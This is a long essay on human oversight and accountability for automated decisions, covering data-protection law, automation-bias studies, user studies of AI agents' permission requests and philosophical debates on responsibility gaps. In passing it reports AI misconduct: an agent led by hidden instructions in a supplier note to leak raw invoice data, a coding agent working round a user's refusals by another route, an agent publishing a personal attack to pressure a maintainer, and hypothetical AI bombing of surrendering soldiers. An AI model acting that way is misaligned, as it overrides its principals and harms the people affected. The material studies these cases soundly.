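### What the law requires of the person involved

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The automatic refusal of an online loan application is one example. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to human intervention, to give their point of view and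 to contest the decision.

The GDPR restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, which gives organisations a reason to add a clerk who clicks "approve" on whatever the program decides. European data protection regulators said in guidance revised in 2018 that a token gesture would not count as human involvement. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

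Sometimes the person and the program belong to different companies, as in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that lawyers usually call SCHUFA. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy when she asked which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

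The Court held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information.

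After this ruling, a company cannot avoid Article 22 just by leaving the last step to a client who nearly always follows its score. But a high rate of agreement does not show that the client's staff use no judgment. If the scores are good, a loan officer who studies every application carefully will also agree with most of them.

Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is based solely on automated processing if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", so the quality of a person's involvement is now part of the legal definition. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how much the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it lets a minister specify which cases do or don't qualify. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a British report on automated decisions, says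 that human review should be timely and competent as well as meaningful.

The same Act, whose new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026, also loosened the rules on automated decisions. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a shift from a general ban to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for sensitive data such as health records.

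The Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. Under that test, the decision the hospital supervisor approved would not count as entirely automated if his screen had a "reject" button, even though he never considered using it.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems, including many that score credit or screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it. In *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto object that this presumes almost superhuman abilities, and that oversight may become "an empty shell" when people monitor systems they do not fully understand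 or control.

Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. FEDIL, a business federation in Luxembourg, lists human oversight among the postponed duties.

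### How often people catch a program's mistakes

In 2022, Ben Green, a researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, reviewed 41 policies on human oversight of such algorithms. He concluded from the experimental evidence that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem legitimate, because officials can point to the person in charge instead of fixing the algorithm. He would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, then submit the justification and the evidence to public review.

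Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions in the main set wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20 per cent of the time, and even the most experienced were correct only 46 per cent of the time. The radiologists had first seen ten mammograms with only correct suggestions, which probably encouraged them to trust the system.

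People may defer to other people as readily as to algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and reported in 2023 that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more than the same prediction from a human expert. If so, having a human expert make the recommendation instead of an algorithm will not solve the problem.

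### One simulated day and three ways to give permission

Three studies from the second half of 2026 examined how people respond when an AI agent asks for permission. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) analysed the decisions of 113 Americans who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. The agent proposed 18 actions, and the day's tasks required 11 of them. The other seven went beyond the tasks and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages and permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

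One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model had already reviewed the actions. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven that went beyond the tasks. Participants in the third group wrote standing rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. Five actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

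| | Approval of every action | Automated review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average requests per participant | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the agent asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average time, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

The group with standing rules blocked the least. After statistical adjustment, its blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that approved every action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The 14.5-point gap with automated review was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

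The rules settled very few decisions in advance. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". The third group faced 245 unrequested actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these and "allow" rules let 15 through. The agent asked about the other 199, and participants approved 133 of them.

Selection may explain part of the high approval rate, because people who strongly objected to an action could set "never" and would not see the request. Selection cannot explain the lower overall blocking rate, which includes the actions that "never" rules stopped. Yan could not determine why participants approved so many requests. Assignment to the groups was also not fully random, because Yan added participants to the third group later, but the gap was similar among the first 94 participants.

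Users may welcome an action outside the original task. All 31 participants whose agent asked whether to call the airport to confirm the flight said yes, and they could authorise something new because the money and data in the scenario were supposedly theirs. More worryingly, participants approved 24 of 56 unrequested actions that they had said beforehand the agent should never take. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but nothing real was at stake for them. Participants in all three groups reported a similar sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much they blocked.

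### An attachment with a history

The participants in Yan's experiment judged each action from its description. Sometimes the description is accurate and the problem lies in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to reconcile invoices and send the auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look fine, as each $9,000 deposit did in the earlier example.

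Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to review 12 requests each, half of which broke the user's instructions. They divided the volunteers into four groups of 20, and each group saw a different screen.

| What the reviewer saw | Forbidden actions approved, of 120 | Legitimate actions approved, of 120 | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 66 | 110 | 16.3 seconds |
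| The exact details of the action as well | 52 | 108 | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 39 | 105 | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged around the action's consequence | 29 | 103 | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, a sentence above the buttons on the fourth screen explained that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and linked to the evidence. The reviewer still had to decide whether sending the file broke the instructions.

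Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts, and the benefit of arranging those facts is uncertain. After adjustment, reviewers who saw the fourth screen approved 7.9 percentage points fewer forbidden actions than those who saw the log, but the 95 per cent credible interval ran from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers made 7 wrong approvals out of 30 with each screen.

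Even on the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the forbidden actions. They might do worse at work, where forbidden requests are much rarer and people get used to clicking "approve".

### What software practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission. Of those 107, 48 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them and 21 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee, who had three hours to deliver some work, said they read nothing and tested the result afterwards.

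About three quarters of these practitioners said they looked more closely when an agent asked to write or delete files or gain higher privileges, and 82 per cent said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment. This could be a sensible way to use limited attention, since a mistake in an isolated test folder is usually easy to undo. But the participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so they may be less careful in practice than they reported.

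One interviewee turned down several requests from a coding agent, which eventually stopped asking and carried on by another route. The interviewee could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people reject a whole approach as well as a single action. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because people may click "allow" out of fatigue. A program that learned to predict permission from those clicks could approve the kinds of actions people had allowed only because they were tired.

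### The case for imperfect approval

Imperfect reviewers still catch errors. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study stopped 54 of the 120 forbidden actions, even with only a short description. That is a good reason to keep reviewers if the alternative is no review at all.

Monitoring software is often another alternative. Hossain and colleagues also tested a program that traced where each file came from and blocked anything it flagged or could not assess. It cut the forbidden actions that one agent carried out from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with hidden attacks, while the legitimate tasks completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. The volunteers took a different test, so these figures don't show whether the program does better than people. They do suggest that software should handle violations it can trace, leaving reviewers more time for cases that require judgment. If Green is right,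 an organisation that relies on human reviewers may never build such a monitor.

A second argument is that a human approver gives the affected person someone to address. A patient can tell a supervisor something the form has no field for. This is valuable if the supervisor can look into what she says and change the decision. If he can only read the result back to her, she is no more likely to get it corrected. Whether he should take the blame for a wrong decision is a separate question.

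Approvers also don't have to examine every case. Suppose the hospital makes 10,000 transfers a month, 100 of which break its rules, and the supervisor has 100 hours to review them. If he reviews them all, he has 36 seconds for each. If he picks 600 at random, he has ten minutes for each and can expect to find about six violations, assuming he recognises every one he sees. The chance that his sample contains none is about 1 in 500, so he is almost certain to learn that something is wrong and has time to find out why.

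The other 94 or so violations will go through in the meantime. Sampling lets people supervise the pipeline, but no person approves the transfers outside the sample. Sampling is therefore unsuitable where each mistake is serious and irreversible, or where the law requires a person to consider each case.

Standing rules are another way to save attention, and the need for them may grow. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of requests as agents spread, and warns of "reflexive approval". A supervisor who studies a class of transfers can decide them in advance, like the officials who adopt a rule cancelling any interest below A$10. Most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask" rules, which left the decision for later. Better-informed users with narrower categories might decide more in advance.

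### When a click is a judgment

Clicking "approve" is an exercise of judgment if the approver has considered the matter he is responsible for, would have refused had he found a serious problem, and could have stopped the action by refusing. Otherwise, the click is only an input to the process. It supplies the value "approved" from an account with the right role, which the pipeline requires just as it requires "true" in the consent field.

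Counting refusals does not distinguish a careful supervisor from one who only wants to look careful. Suppose 20 of a hospital's 1,000 transfers break the rules. The careful supervisor refuses 15 of them and 5 valid ones, so he approves 980. The other supervisor refuses 20 at random and also approves 980, but on average he stops fewer than one of the bad transfers. The hospital could tell them apart by adding test files with known problems and seeing who refuses them.

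A judgment can be mistaken. If the supervisor opens the patient's old form, misreads the name of the study and approves the transfer, he has still made a judgment, and he can tell the hospital why he approved it.

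## Whether responsibility disappears when software decides

A supervisor who approves a transfer can explain his decision, and the hospital can discipline him if he was careless, but it can't discipline the program that checked the file. A famous page, supposedly from a 1979 training session at IBM, states the sweeping conclusion that a computer must never make a management decision because it "can never be held accountable".

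Nobody has established where the page came from. In *A computer can never be held accountable*, Willison (2025) believes the image first appeared online in a Twitter post in February 2017. The poster said it came from internal training at IBM, and later said a flood had destroyed the original in 2019. An IBM archivist searched for the presentation several times without finding it. This is only weak evidence against the story, because branch offices apparently often produced material that never reached the archive.

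### The missing premise

To justify a ban on computers making management decisions, the argument needs the added premise that whatever makes such a decision must itself be accountable for it. The author may have made the weaker assumption that someone must be accountable for every management decision. Managers could then let a computer decide and answer for the result themselves, as a minister answers to parliament for what civil servants do. For the purposes of accountability, every computer decision would be a decision of management.

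The assumption that responsibility disappears when software decides is hard to defend. Australia's companies regulator lets a program decide on business names, and the law treats each decision as the regulator's own, so an applicant who is wrongly refused has someone to complain to.

The alternative conclusion has a different weakness, because it makes managers accountable for decisions they may not have foreseen and could not have prevented. A decision can legally be theirs without their deserving blame for it. Philosophers have long disputed whether anyone deserves blame for such decisions, and the answer depends partly on what "responsible" means.

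### Character, explanation and blame

Suppose a hospital's data manager bought the classifier that missed Mrs Okafor's name. If the manager knew that it often missed Nigerian names and didn't care, the purchase expresses her character or judgment, and philosophers would call it attributable to her. She is answerable if she owes others an explanation. She probably owes Mrs Okafor one whatever she knew, because she chose the classifier. She is blameworthy if she deserves resentment or a sanction. If the supplier had shown her convincing but false test results, she would still have to explain why she trusted them, but the explanation would probably clear her of blame.

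The political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or an oversight committee, which can ask questions, pass judgment and sometimes impose sanctions. In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) point out that the person who must answer to the forum need not have caused the harm. An institution may choose someone because of her rank, or because she can explain what happened. A hospital's chief executive can therefore be accountable in Bovens's sense for an error that nobody would blame her for.

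### Nissenbaum's four barriers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who is also one of Cooper's co-authors, warned that computers were eroding accountability. She started from Joel Feinberg's analysis of blame, on which a moral agent is to blame for a harm if the agent caused it by acting faultily. People are accountable, in her view, when they step forward to answer for harms for which they are to blame. She identified four barriers to this:

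- Many hands make the cause hard to trace. Several teams write the software, it depends on other companies' programs, and the hardware may also have contributed.
- Developers describe errors as "bugs", as if they were natural hazards, which makes it harder to see that somebody was at fault.
- People blame the computer and stop looking for a person. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting.
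- Software companies claim strong property rights in their products while disclaiming liability for the harm they cause.

One of her examples was the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses. Some died and others were seriously injured.

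With machine learning, developers can make the old excuses in new forms. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94 per cent accuracy, so it would misclassify about 600 of every 10,000 patients. If one of those patients complains, the developers can reply that the program is performing as they promised. If she says that this doesn't excuse the error in her case, they can call it a bug. But somebody decided that 94 per cent was good enough, and she can ask that person to justify the decision.

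Attitudes to errors can also change. As debugging tools improve, people can come to see mistakes they once considered inevitable as negligent. Many computer scientists treated discriminatory results as a problem to fix rather than dismissing them as an unavoidable feature of machine learning.

Under Nissenbaum's argument, someone can still be to blame, but that person may be hard to identify or protected by a contract. Better records and stricter rules could therefore do much to restore accountability, though they would do less if, as others have argued, sometimes nobody is at fault.

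### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave that argument its best-known form. He was a programmer at a German university's computing centre and later became a philosopher. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. People are justly responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose among alternatives.
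2. A machine that learns while it operates changes the rules it acts on, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict or control everything it does.
3. Therefore nobody is justly responsible for some of what it does.
4. Society cannot realistically give up such machines.
5. Therefore society needs a new way to deal with these cases.

The manufacturer of an ordinary product passes control to the user along with the instructions. A man who burns down his house with a candle that is burning normally is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thinks this division fails for a lift system that learns from the traffic in its building. Such a system might leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss a meeting and costing her company a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay,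 because the lifts had adjusted themselves since it installed them. The system also has to make some mistakes, since it learns by trial and error.

The first premise is ambiguous, because a person can control a risk without controlling a particular outcome. A driver who speeds past a school can't predict whether he will hit a child, but he is responsible if he does. Matthias replies that statistical knowledge of how a machine performs doesn't rule out errors. That is true, but people are often responsible for risks they knowingly impose on others. He concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such a system without adequate warnings. He calls this a different point, but it may be the most important one for the executive's company.

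Another of his examples is a program that checks patients for lung cancer where no experienced pathologist is available. Its designers made it err on the side of false alarms, because missing a cancer is worse. A healthy patient who receives a frightening diagnosis is harmed by a choice that people made in advance and can defend.

Some cases remain in which everyone tested carefully and gave proper warnings, but the machine still caused a kind of harm that nobody could have foreseen. Matthias himself describes a blameless accident that involves no machine learning. A technician on Earth is steering a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, when the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost. If that is acceptable, a similar accident with a learning machine does not obviously threaten morality. It might if such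 accidents became common, or if companies could escape blame by choosing machines they didn't understand. In the second case, though, the companies could be blamed for choosing those machines.

Matthias later put more emphasis on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". This is closer to Nissenbaum's complaint about owners who avoid liability than to Matthias's original argument about control.

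### Sparrow on killer robots

Robert Sparrow, whose doubts about moral machines came up earlier, applied a similar argument to war. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI knows that they are surrendering. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it may want to frighten other enemy soldiers. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that nobody could justly face one here:

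1. It is wrong to use a kind of weapon in war if, typically, nobody can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot justly answer for this attack, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices that they neither predicted nor controlled.
3. The commander cannot justly answer for it, because the machine chose its own target.
4. The machine cannot answer for it, because nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
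5. Therefore it is wrong to use such weapons.

Sparrow defends the first premise by appealing to respect for the enemy. Killing people without anyone taking responsibility treats them like vermin, he says, and their relatives are entitled to know who decided and why. He allows for accidents, since the premise concerns weapons for which it is normal that no one is responsible. He also accepts that a commander is responsible for artillery shells that land off target. He thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were similar enough to artillery for the same rule to apply, so his argument is about machines that really choose.

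The second and third premises depend on Sparrow's claim that when an agent acts autonomously, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This seems false of people. A contract killer chooses freely and is fully responsible for the murder, but so is the client who hired him. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who make decisions without being mature enough to answer for them. He says nobody is responsible for the civilians these children kill. But a commander who arms children and sends them into a village seems clearly to blame, even if he can't predict whom they will shoot.

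*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects Sparrow's argument because it rests on an incoherent assumption. The objection could be developed as a dilemma. If the aircraft makes decisions for reasons of its own, it begins to look like a moral agent that could answer for them; otherwise, the decisions belong to the people who built and deployed it. Sparrow would reply that children fall between these categories, which is plausible, but he would still have to explain why the adults in charge escape responsibility.

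Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, also argues that humans can answer for the attack, because the military chain of command can settle who is responsible. This fits how armies work, since officers regularly answer for operations that no single person controlled. But how much blame an officer deserves should still depend on what they knew and could have done.

### Replies to the gap

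In 2021, the philosopher Daniel Tigard argued that there is no responsibility gap. He thinks a lack of control does not imply a lack of responsibility, because holding someone responsible involves more than blame and punishment. People also ask for explanations, reassess one another's character and try to change one another's behaviour, and Tigard thinks these practices are flexible enough to include new technology. His reply works well for explanation and correction, but it may not satisfy a woman who wants someone punished for her brother's death. John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases where people want to punish somebody but have no suitable target.

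Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, also writing in 2021, reject the assumption that there is only one gap with one cause. They accept that Matthias identified a real risk, which they call the culpability gap, and add three others. Applied to Mrs Okafor's record, the four gaps would look like this:

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame | Everyone took reasonable care, and the classifier still missed her name |
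| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to those it affects | The doctor she asks has no idea why the classifier missed it |
| Public accountability | An official who can explain it to the public | The hospital's director can't tell a parliamentary committee how the classifier works, because the supplier keeps it secret |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise and fulfil their duty to prevent harm | No engineer thinks that testing the classifier on Nigerian names is part of the job |

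The division matters because the gaps have different remedies. Training engineers might close the last gap without making the classifier's output any easier to explain. Even a perfect explanation of the output would not make anyone culpable if everyone had taken care.

Other philosophers accept that perhaps nobody is at fault, but propose that somebody should take responsibility anyway. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2015) argue that a person can accept responsibility in advance for what a machine will do, in exchange for the prestige of an office. A commander would agree to this when she takes up her post. Since she has volunteered, Champagne and Tonkens reject Sparrow's premise that it would be unjust to hold her responsible for what the machine does.

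Maximilian Kiener argued in 2022 that this goes too far. He assumes for the sake of argument that responsibility gaps exist, but denies that they have to stay open. In his view, people can make themselves answerable for harm caused by AI, even after it has happened, though they can't make themselves deserve punishment for it. He treats this as a normative power, like the power to consent. The restriction to answerability is sensible, since a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not come to deserve it, but she can promise to explain to his victim what went wrong. However, people are free not to use this power, and the gap will stay open if nobody does.

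In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making*, on the Blog of the APA, Trystan Goetze argues that some people have a duty to answer for automated decisions even when they are not to blame for them. Goetze accepts that blame requires control and knowledge, but denies that blame is the only kind of responsibility. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, parents who did nothing wrong should still apologise, explain what happened and help repair the window. Goetze attributes this duty to "moral entanglement", a relationship in which one party's actions are closely bound up with another's identity. Goetze argues that computing professionals are entangled in this way with the systems they create, as are the staff who deploy them. Both groups should explain a system's decisions, apologise for its errors and replace any system that nobody can explain.

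The comparison with parents is less convincing for junior employees. An engineer whose manager ignored her warning against releasing a system is entangled with it through her work. It seems unfair to expect her to apologise while the manager says nothing, and she may have no power to replace the system. The duty fits people better the more say they had in the decision to use the system.

### Whether the machine could answer for itself

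If a machine could be responsible for its own decisions, some of these gaps would close. Sparrow considers whether an intelligent robot could be punished by docking its wages, restricting its movements or destroying it. He thinks none of these would count as punishment unless the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy. A robot like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still risk someone's life.

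Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that a being could be morally responsible without feeling anything. It would need to act intentionally, possess moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and Semler finds that none of these capacities requires conscious experience. For example, a traveller who packs her passport for Zurich believes Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. A being that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want it to stop, and that hurting them is wrong.

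Semler then imagines a being that behaves exactly like a human but has no experiences. It has injured someone, can explain why that was wrong, and offers compensation. If responsibility depends on understanding and responding to moral reasons, it is hard to say what this being lacks. Semler admits that the argument is partly speculative, because no such being exists, and that it won't persuade philosophers who think responsibility depends on emotions. The conclusion doesn't apply to simple chatbots, which Semler says are not moral agents.

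When people blame an oil company for a spill and a court fines it, its members can feel ashamed and its owners lose money, so the fine gives people a reason to change what the company does. Companies may therefore be weaker evidence than they seem that something without feelings can be accountable. A program has no money unless somebody provides it, and a fine would fall on whoever did. Semler leaves open whether companies are moral agents and claims only that a lack of consciousness would not disqualify them.

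Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist, argues against holding machines accountable in *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, an opinion article published by Undark in March 2026. He describes how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the programming library Matplotlib, rejected code that an AI agent had submitted. The agent then researched him and published a personal attack on its blog, apparently to shame him into accepting the code. The person who ran the agent later contacted Shambaugh anonymously and said it had acted on its own with little oversight.

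Schiavi argues that an agent can simulate regret but cannot truly apologise, repair the damage or bear a sanction. Its owner could retrain it or switch it off, which might protect the next volunteer, but this is more like replacing faulty brakes than punishing a driver. An apology usually includes a commitment to behave better. The agent can't guarantee that it will, because its owner can change its instructions or start another copy.

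These points are persuasive about present agents, but would be less so about a machine with lasting aims, its own property and a reliable memory of its actions. Even then, the owner might share the blame, as the contract killer's client does. In Shambaugh's case, "little oversight" is a poor excuse, because the owner was the person who could have supervised the agent.

### Legal personhood

A legal person is anything that can hold legal rights and duties. It need not be a moral agent; newborn babies and companies, for example, are legal persons. The law could therefore assign duties to machines by making them legal persons, without first settling whether they have minds. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility for machines, partly to avoid that question.

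In 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" that would be responsible for the damage they caused. The Commission did not propose such a law, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality. In the United States, Idaho banned personhood for AI in 2022, along with personhood for animals and features of the environment, and Utah passed a similar law in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from owning property.

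Schiavi opposes legal personhood for software agents because it would invite what he calls "responsibility laundering", in which people say the agent did it, not them. The danger is greatest if the agent has no assets. A lender could run its loan program as a separate legal person with an empty bank account, and an applicant who won a case against the program would collect nothing. Lawmakers could require the program to hold money or insurance, but they could require the same of the lender. A ban on personhood prevents this manoeuvre but doesn't determine whether the applicant should sue the lender or the company that wrote the program.

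## Who should answer for an automated decision

If a lender's program wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant could blame the employee who signed the refusal (the approver), the lender that used the program (the deployer) or the company that wrote it (the developer). Arguments for blaming one over the others rest on five criteria: control over the decision, knowledge of the risk, benefit from the system, the ability to prevent harm cheaply, and the applicant's chance of getting redress.

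Control and knowledge matter most for blame, as Matthias assumed. *Beyond Personhood* (Dai, 2024) quotes a similar test from Christian List and Philip Pettit that also requires the agent to be able to judge whether its options are right or wrong.

The other criteria can justify making someone pay even if they did nothing wrong. A careful lender keeps the profit from a program that decides thousands of applications a day, so it seems fair for the lender to pay for the program's mistakes too. The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the law should consider who can avoid accidents most cheaply. A right to sue a foreign software company may be worth little to an applicant who has never heard of it.

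These criteria can point to different parties. The supplier knew most about the training of the classifier that missed Mrs Okafor's name. The hospital knew more about its patients and was the only party she could easily have phoned.

### The person who approved

The strongest argument for holding the approver accountable is that she was the last person who could have stopped the action and the only one who saw this case. If one click would have shown her the problem, she was better placed to catch it than the developer or the deployer's directors. She may also look more carefully if she knows she will have to explain her decision.

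American aviation rules take this approach, making the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, objects that the rule has stayed the same for decades while computers have taken over much of the flying. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. This protects the technology's reputation and draws attention away from the people who designed and managed it.

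One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, so the autopilot disengaged and the pilots had to take control. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the aircraft stalled. The angle became so steep that the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped announcing the stall. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

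News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Elish points out that, under its certification, the autopilot was working correctly if it gave the pilots a specified time to take over. By that standard, only the pilots could have failed. The certification did not cover how well people and the autopilot worked together.

Elish also discusses a crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, in which a Volvo test car running Uber's self-driving software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Bus and Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle* quotes investigators' finding that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. The Volvo's own safety features, which might have stopped the car, were off while Uber's software was driving. According to Fortune (2019), the safety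 driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was watching a video on a mobile device.

Soon after the crash, the local police chief said that Uber was probably not at fault but that she might seek charges against the driver. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. In 2020 they charged the driver, Vasquez, with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

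Vasquez had more control than the phrase "moral crumple zone" suggests. Her job was to watch the road, and she could have put the device away. But she had not designed the software or turned off the Volvo's automatic braking. Fortune reports that Uber had cut its test crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and that its self-driving unit had no formal safety plan. People pay less attention when a machine rarely needs them, and Uber was better placed than Vasquez to plan for that.

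It is therefore fair to hold Vasquez responsible for not watching the road, but her failure does not excuse Uber's decisions. Likewise, an approver should answer for her own carelessness, but not for everything the system does. She also usually can't afford to compensate the people the system harms.

### The organisation that used the system

The deployer decides whether to use a system, what to use it for, and when to stop. It usually profits from the system, deals directly with the people affected, and hears their complaints first.

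The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows why the deployer can be the natural party to sue. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot said that travellers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused a partial refund.

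Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for the British Columbia tribunal, said the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

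Sookman (2024) calls the decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, 2024 BCCRT 149, an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in an email to other legal scholars, describes it as a low-level decision that analyses the problem rather superficially. The decision does not make deployers automatically liable for a chatbot's mistakes. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but he did not explain what care would have been enough, and the airline gave him no information about the chatbot. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly could argue that its case is different.

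The main objection to holding deployers accountable is that they may not understand what they are using. A small clinic that buys a diagnostic program can't inspect the training data or rewrite the code, and the supplier may refuse to answer its questions. But the clinic can choose another product, limit what it uses the program for, or go without. This reply is weaker if every supplier is equally secretive, or if an insurer or a government requires the clinic to use a particular system.

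California has recently placed more duties on deployers. In *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, Pitts and Hennessy (2026) interpret new state laws as making hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, answer for how AI behaves in patient care. Another law, signed on 30 September 2026, prohibits employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Its effect, like that of Article 22 of the GDPR, will depend on whether a token approval counts as human involvement.

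### The company that built it

A developer can correct an error for all its customers at once, and it usually knows the most about how the system works. It may therefore be able to prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else.

Suppose a program carries out 10,000 actions, 0.5 per cent of which are errors that cost someone €2,000 each. The expected loss is

10,000 × 0.005 × €2,000 = €100,000.

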